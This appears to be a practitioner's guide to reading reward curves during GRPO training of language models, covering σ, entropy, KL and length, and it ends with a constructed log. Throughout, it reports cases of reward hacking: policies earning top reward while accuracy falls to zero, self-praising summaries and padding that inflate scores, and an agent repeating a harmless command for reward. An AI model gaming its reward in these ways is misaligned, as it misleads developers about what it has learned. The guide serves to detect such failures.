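Song and colleagues keep safety out of the sum for this reason. They give any response that the safety judge flags as unsafe a fixed negative advantage in place of its usual one. The usual advantage is the sum of five ranks, each between −1 and 1, so a fixed value below −5 guarantees that every flagged response ranks below every unflagged one. An unsafe response that the judge misses keeps its usual advantage.

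## Reading reward curves during a run

The average reward shows whether the policy is learning to score well, and the within-group standard deviation σ shows whether its responses to the same prompt still get different scores. Neither shows whether the responses are getting better, so developers also need a held-out measure of quality.

This advice is older than GRPO. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter chat models with PPO. The loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but human raters and GPT-4 did not find the responses better. The paper recommended watching the KL divergence, response length and perplexity (a measure of how improbable a text is under a model), because policies that had collapsed into a fixed pattern wrote longer responses with lower perplexity. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), also on PPO, describes running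 outside benchmarks during training and stopping when results on any benchmark began to worsen. PPO doesn't need groups of responses, so this advice doesn't cover σ or silent groups.

### What the other curves add

When the reward is flat, a KL divergence near zero means the policy has hardly changed, while a growing KL divergence means the policy is changing without improving its score.

Entropy measures how randomly the policy chooses the next token. An entropy of 0.4 is equivalent to an even choice among 1.5 tokens, and 0.05 to a choice among 1.05. *What Broke & Why* calls entropy the most predictive curve and describes a slide from 0.4 to below 0.05 as the usual sign of collapse. It reports that, with checker rewards, most failed runs show a warning on some curve 30 to 100 steps before the reward breaks. As starting points to adjust, it suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10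 for about ten steps or KL passes about 0.5.

A slow decline in entropy is normal, though. *Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) reports one in most of the methods it compared, with no clear correlation between entropy trends and final performance. Entropy can also rise before a collapse, as it did in a search agent described below, so a sharp change in either direction is a reason to read some responses.

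Response length is worth plotting because a policy can change it easily. *The post-training instrument cluster* (von Csefalvay, 2026), a practitioner's guide, also suggests comparing the scores of finished responses with those of responses that hit the length limit. A large difference means the limit is influencing training.

The gradient norm is the length of the gradient vector, and spikes in it often come before training breaks down. Under GRPO, the norm doesn't necessarily shrink when scores within a group move closer together, because GRPO divides their differences from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, σ. The norm tends to fall when more groups have identical scores, since those groups contribute no gradient from the rewards. The KL penalty still contributes a gradient, so the norm can be above zero even when the policy isn't learning from the rewards.

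### Why the loss and the mean advantage are poor guides

Under GRPO, the loss starts near zero regardless of how good the responses are. On the first update after sampling, the reward part of the loss is minus the average advantage, and the advantages in each group sum to zero. The gradient can still be nonzero, because each advantage multiplies a different ∇ log π. A group with varied rewards therefore gives the same loss as a group with identical rewards, although only the group with varied rewards changes the policy.

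Much of the movement in the loss curve comes from other terms. A KL penalty in the loss adds β × KL, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, even in a good run. If the trainer averages over all the tokens in a group, longer responses count for more. Suppose a 100-token response has an advantage of 1 and a 300-token response has an advantage of −1. The loss is then −(100 − 300)/400, or 0.5. If the longer response had scored higher instead, the loss would be −0.5.

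The loss can reveal little about how an agent's behavior is changing. In *Learning to Present* (2026), the loss stayed in a narrow band for 1,000 steps while an agent trained to make slide presentations first improved and then stopped making slides altogether.

The mean advantage is zero in every group because of the centring, so it can only reveal a bug. Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a textbook chapter, recommends the standard deviation of the advantages instead. Under GRPO, this gives the same information as the fraction of silent groups (those whose scores are all equal), because dividing by σ sets the standard deviation to 1 in every other group. If a share s of groups is silent, the standard deviation over the batch is √(1 − s), or 0.71 when half are silent. With no silent groups, it would stay at 1 even if the gaps between a reward model's scores shrank from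 whole points to hundredths. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so its standard deviation would show the shrinkage.

### Six patterns

| Pattern | Likely causes | Check that separates them | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward up, σ falling | Mastery, lost diversity or a saturated scorer | Read whole groups, then score them with a second judge | Harder prompts for mastery, an earlier checkpoint for lost diversity, a finer scorer for saturation |
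| Reward flat, σ near zero | Prompts too easy or too hard, identical responses, or a scorer that misses differences | Compare the reward with the ends of its scale, then read a group | Change the difficulty, restore diversity or replace the scorer |
| Reward flat, σ high | Noisy scores, updates that are too small, or reward terms that conflict | Score the same responses twice, check KL and plot each term | Reduce the noise, raise the learning rate or reweight the terms |
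| Reward up, held-out quality down | Over-optimization, overfitting to the training prompts, or loss of an unrelated skill | Apply the held-out measure to training prompts too, and test the target skill directly | Return to the best checkpoint and repair the reward or the data |
| Sudden jump in σ | A new habit in some responses, an extreme score, or a change in the code | Sort responses by score and compare the top and bottom | Correct the reward if the habit is bad, limit the outlier or fix the code |
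| Reward jumps after the prompt mix changes | Different score offsets or difficulty | Score the checkpoints before and after on one fixed set of prompts | Start a new baseline for the curve |

### When the spread shrinks

A model can be improving while σ falls. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) trained several models on GSM8K, and most of the accuracy gains came in about the first 500 steps. Over the same period, the coefficient of variation of the rewards (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell sharply, then levelled off above zero.

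The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation σ divided by the mean, can exaggerate the loss of spread because it also falls when the mean rises. If rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it equals √((1 − p)/p), where p is the success rate. As p rises from 0.25 to 0.75, the coefficient falls from 1.73 to 0.58, even though σ is 0.43 at both success rates.

The same pair of curves can appear when the policy has learned nothing useful. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used GRPO to train against learned reward models that score the steps of mathematical reasoning. With one of them, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps while accuracy dropped to 0 percent. If every response gets the top score, σ is zero, as it is after mastery, but the two cases can be distinguished by the accuracy curve.

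A flat reward with σ near zero often means that the responses have become identical. *RLNVR* (2025) reports scores for individual groups in a 347-step run with eight responses per prompt. A group from the first 80 steps had a mean of 0.36 and a σ of 0.072. In a group from steps 80 to 100, σ was only 0.013 but the mean was still 0.36, so the average reward would not have shown the change. After step 100, all eight responses to a prompt were the same title and link.

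The policy probably converged on the template because it avoided the penalties, and stayed there because once every response used it, no score differences remained to push the policy away. The paper's suggested explanation, that the policy learned to prefer identical responses because they produce no gradient, doesn't work because a zero gradient can't reinforce any behavior.

The prompts can also be the cause. In *GHPO* (2025), about 60 percent of the problems in a batch were still too hard for the model late in training. Groups sampled from such problems score at the bottom of the reward scale, and groups from problems the model has mastered score at the top. A flat reward in the middle, as in *RLNVR*, suggests a template or an insensitive scorer, unless the batch mixes very easy and very hard prompts.

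*SEVA* (2026) describes a fact-checking agent trained with right-or-wrong rewards. The σ of its rewards fell to about 0.05 after 350 steps, when the gradient was effectively zero. In a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, σ is at least 0.33, so if 0.05 was an average over groups of that size, at most about one group in seven contained both.

### When σ stays high and the reward doesn't move

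The evidence for this pattern is mostly practitioners' advice and reasoning. Von Csefalvay interprets a σ that stays high as a sign that the policy isn't learning to prefer the better responses, and recommends checking the reward function and learning rate. But σ can also stay high in a healthy run, for example when a curriculum keeps success rates near one half.

In the closest experiment, a Dark Room run with random values in the reward, Wang's agent ended with less than half the baseline's success rate. Scoring the same responses again would have revealed this noise immediately, because the scores would have changed. A typical learned reward model also makes repeatable errors, which rescoring would not reveal.

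### When quality falls behind the reward

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the score from a learned helpfulness reward model rose during training while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declined. The paper presents this as exploitation of the reward model. However, a contest score doesn't measure helpfulness, and the policy could have become more helpful while getting worse at programming. Human ratings of helpfulness would distinguish between these explanations.

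With the other reward model in *Reward Under Attack*, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4 percent. Training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing the responses without changing their mathematics lowered it to 0.472, so about 43 percent of the gain came from style. The rest of the gain survived rephrasing, but it can't have come from correctness either, because almost no answers were correct.

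Word counts can sometimes reveal reward hacking. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared two versions of a 32-billion-parameter writing model. The version trained on scores from an ordinary reward model wrote responses with an average length of 1,872, and its explanations or praise of its own text averaged 417. For the version trained with a pairwise judge and a different algorithm, the averages were 1,292 and 58.

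An AI judge may have the same bias toward long answers as the reward model. In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025), human raters mostly agreed with an AI judge's ranking of seven models, except that they marked down one model, trained with a general reward model, for being too wordy.

Two recent papers make this comparison during the run. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on legal reasoning, computes a more trustworthy reward for every training response but gives it zero weight in the update. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) takes measurements with a separate gold reward model every 50 steps. It also checks how often the training reward model and the gold model agree on pairs of the policy's current responses. This agreement rate shows whether the training reward model's scores still rank the kind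 of text the policy now writes.

A gap can also come from overfitting to the training prompts. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) trained three models on GSM8K and found that, with four responses per prompt, held-out reward lagged well behind training reward for two of them. The paper calls this a sign of reward hacking, but the task is mathematics with known answers, so the policies may instead have learned the training problems better than new ones. If the held-out measure improves on training prompts but not on new ones, overfitting is the more likely cause.

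### Sudden jumps

When a new habit spreads through the policy's responses, σ can rise and then fall again. Suppose a share q of the responses to a prompt has the habit, and the habit changes the score by d. If it is unrelated to the other differences between responses, it adds

q(1 − q)d²

to the within-group variance. This is largest when half the responses have the habit and disappears when all of them do. A habit worth 2 points therefore adds up to 1 to the variance, and once it is universal the only trace is an average reward 2 points higher. von Csefalvay associates sudden drops in σ with shortcuts, which fits the second half of this process.

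*R²PO* (2026) reports the nearest published case. Between steps 2,500 and 3,000 of a GRPO run, the variance of the reward on the test set rose above its level at the start of training. The policy had begun to repeat the tags that mark its reasoning. The training reward only required the tags to be present, but the evaluation script accepted them only once. Because this variance was across a test set, the case supports the general idea rather than the formula for a single group.

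A jump in reward after a change in the prompts can usually occur without any change in the policy's behaviour. *NGRPO* (2025) reports that its method and DAPO show a lower average reward than other methods because they drop groups in which every response is correct. If 30 percent of groups are all correct and the others average 0.36, dropping the all-correct groups would lower the average from 0.55 to 0.36 with the policy unchanged. With a reward model, the offsets also shift the average, although this is inferred from arithmetic rather than shown in a published run.

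### Runs in which the reward fell

Some collapses are visible in the reward itself. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, used REINFORCE to train a 7-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, with a checker that marked answers right or wrong. The model's success rate rose from 25 to 81 percent in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. GRPO also declined in shorter runs of 20 steps, ending about 17 points below its peak on average. The decline typically began around step 17, which left little time to react.

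Reward can also crash when a language model scores the responses. *ODRPO* (2026) reports that this happened with ordinary GRPO and a 30-billion-parameter judge, about 60 percent of the way through the first pass over the data.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, found an earlier warning in a search agent trained with right-or-wrong rewards. From step 60 to step 120, the reward kept rising while the probability the policy assigned to correct responses slowly declined. After step 120, that probability fell sharply, the reward began to drop, and entropy and the gradient norm surged. Response length stayed nearly constant throughout. Where known correct responses exist, their probability is therefore a useful extra curve.

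In other runs, response length was the better clue. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), a paper on making models less sycophantic, the unmodified GRPO run gained reward early, then collapsed as KL rose and responses became very short. Setting a minimum length stabilized it.

The reward can recover even when the model has lost the behavior it was being trained for. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trained a model to reason about which of two research ideas would do better. Near step 24,000, its responses grew very long and the reward dropped. The reward then returned to its earlier level, but the responses were only nine tokens long and contained no reasoning.

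### A run in which the spread gave no warning

The slide-making agent in *Learning to Present* seemed to be training well, judging by both the level and the spread of its rewards. It received a penalty for each failed action and 0.01 for each successful one, including a command that only reviewed the slides and could never fail. Quality here means the paper's overall score for finished presentations.

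| Steps | Average reward | Lowest to highest reward | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150–199 | −0.655 | −1.063 to −0.250 | 0.724 at step 200 |
| 250–299 | −0.375 | −0.750 to −0.063 | 0 at step 300 |
| 300–349 | −0.238 | −0.688 to 0.000 | – |
| 400–449 | −0.105 | −0.313 to 0.000 | – |

By step 300 the agent took two useful actions and then reviewed its slides for the remaining 33 turns. The high variance at that point came from leftover behaviour of the original model, though the developers first took it for healthy diversity. The gap between the lowest and highest rewards was 0.69 both just before and just after step 300, and it did not start to narrow until step 350. These figures are ranges rather than within-group standard deviations, but a developer waiting for the spread to shrink would have reacted at least 50 steps too late. The number of finished presentations had fallen from 46 of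 48 to none, so counting them would have shown the problem at once.

### Why no threshold for σ carries over

von Csefalvay gives an example alarm that goes off when reward_std falls below 0.05. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) draws its line for a weak signal at 0.01. Neither can serve as a general rule, because σ is in the units of the scorer. In *RLNVR*, 0.07 belonged to the productive phase. For a Bradley–Terry reward model whose σ usually lies near 1, it would mean that the scores hardly separate the responses. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) notes that two popular image scorers, CLIP and HPS-v2.1, give very similar scores to images for the same prompt as a matter of course. An alarm at 0.05 might never stop sounding with them.

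An alarm on reward_std also depends on the version of Hugging Face's trainer, because the definition has changed.

The normal level of the silent fraction depends on the prompts. According to the verl-omni documentation, a value that stays above 0.5 is a sign of saturation or badly chosen difficulty. In Lee and colleagues' stable runs, the fraction stayed below 0.35. In their other runs, it passed 0.5 about 200 steps before accuracy fell. But in the standard run in *EP-GRPO*, it was already 0.54 early in training.

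It makes more sense to compare σ with the noise from scoring the same response twice, and with its value at the start of the run on the same prompts and with the same group size. The verl-omni documentation advises watching for a downward trend in the average σ, which usually appears before the silent fraction jumps.

### A constructed log

The invented numbers below describe a GRPO run with a learned reward model, eight responses per prompt and a fixed mix of prompts. Reward is logged relative to the initial policy's average, so it starts at zero. A second judge compares each checkpoint's responses with the initial policy's on 500 held-out prompts.

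| Step | Average reward | Mean σ | Silent groups | KL per response | Entropy | Length in tokens | Gradient norm | Held-out win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 310 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0% | 3 | 0.52 | 330 | 0.38 | 61% |
| 200 | 1.3 | 0.80 | 0% | 7 | 0.47 | 350 | 0.37 | 66% |
| 300 | 2.2 | 1.15 | 0% | 14 | 0.40 | 520 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 400 | 3.0 | 0.35 | 0% | 25 | 0.22 | 690 | 0.36 | 47% |

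Up to step 200 the run is healthy. Reward and win rate rise together, and σ, entropy and length change slowly.

At step 300 the reward rises faster than before, but σ jumps and responses are about 50 percent longer. The win rate drops from 66 to 60 percent, which is about two standard errors and by itself would justify a closer look but not a decision. The other columns suggest a new habit. The variance grew from 0.64 to 1.32. If half the responses had the habit, it would have to add about 1.65 points to each of them to produce that increase, and it would raise the average reward by 0.83. The average reward rose by 0.9, so one habit could explain nearly all of the gain. If it also explains the extra length, it adds about 340 tokens to each response that has it.

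This explanation predicts that once every response has the habit, the reward will be about 3.0 and the length 690, which matches step 400. But σ should also have returned to about 0.80, and it is only 0.35, so something else has made the scores more alike. The policy is unlikely to have mastered the task, since its win rate is 47 percent. The halved entropy suggests that the responses have become less diverse, though the reward model may also have stopped distinguishing between responses that all have the habit. Reading a few groups and having the second judge score them would show which of these happened.

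The developer should sort the responses from step 300 by score, since only some of them have the habit at that point. If the high-scoring ones all end with a long summary that praises the answer, the reward model should be corrected, for example by training it on additional comparisons in which poor answers have such endings. The next run should use the corrected model and start from step 200, because by step 300 the policy already writes these summaries half the time.

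The silent fraction stayed the same, the gradient norm hardly changed, and an alarm set at σ = 0.05 would not have gone off. If the win rate had instead risen to 75 percent at step 400, the same fall in σ would have been a reason to look for harder prompts, after checking that the second judge didn't just prefer longer answers.
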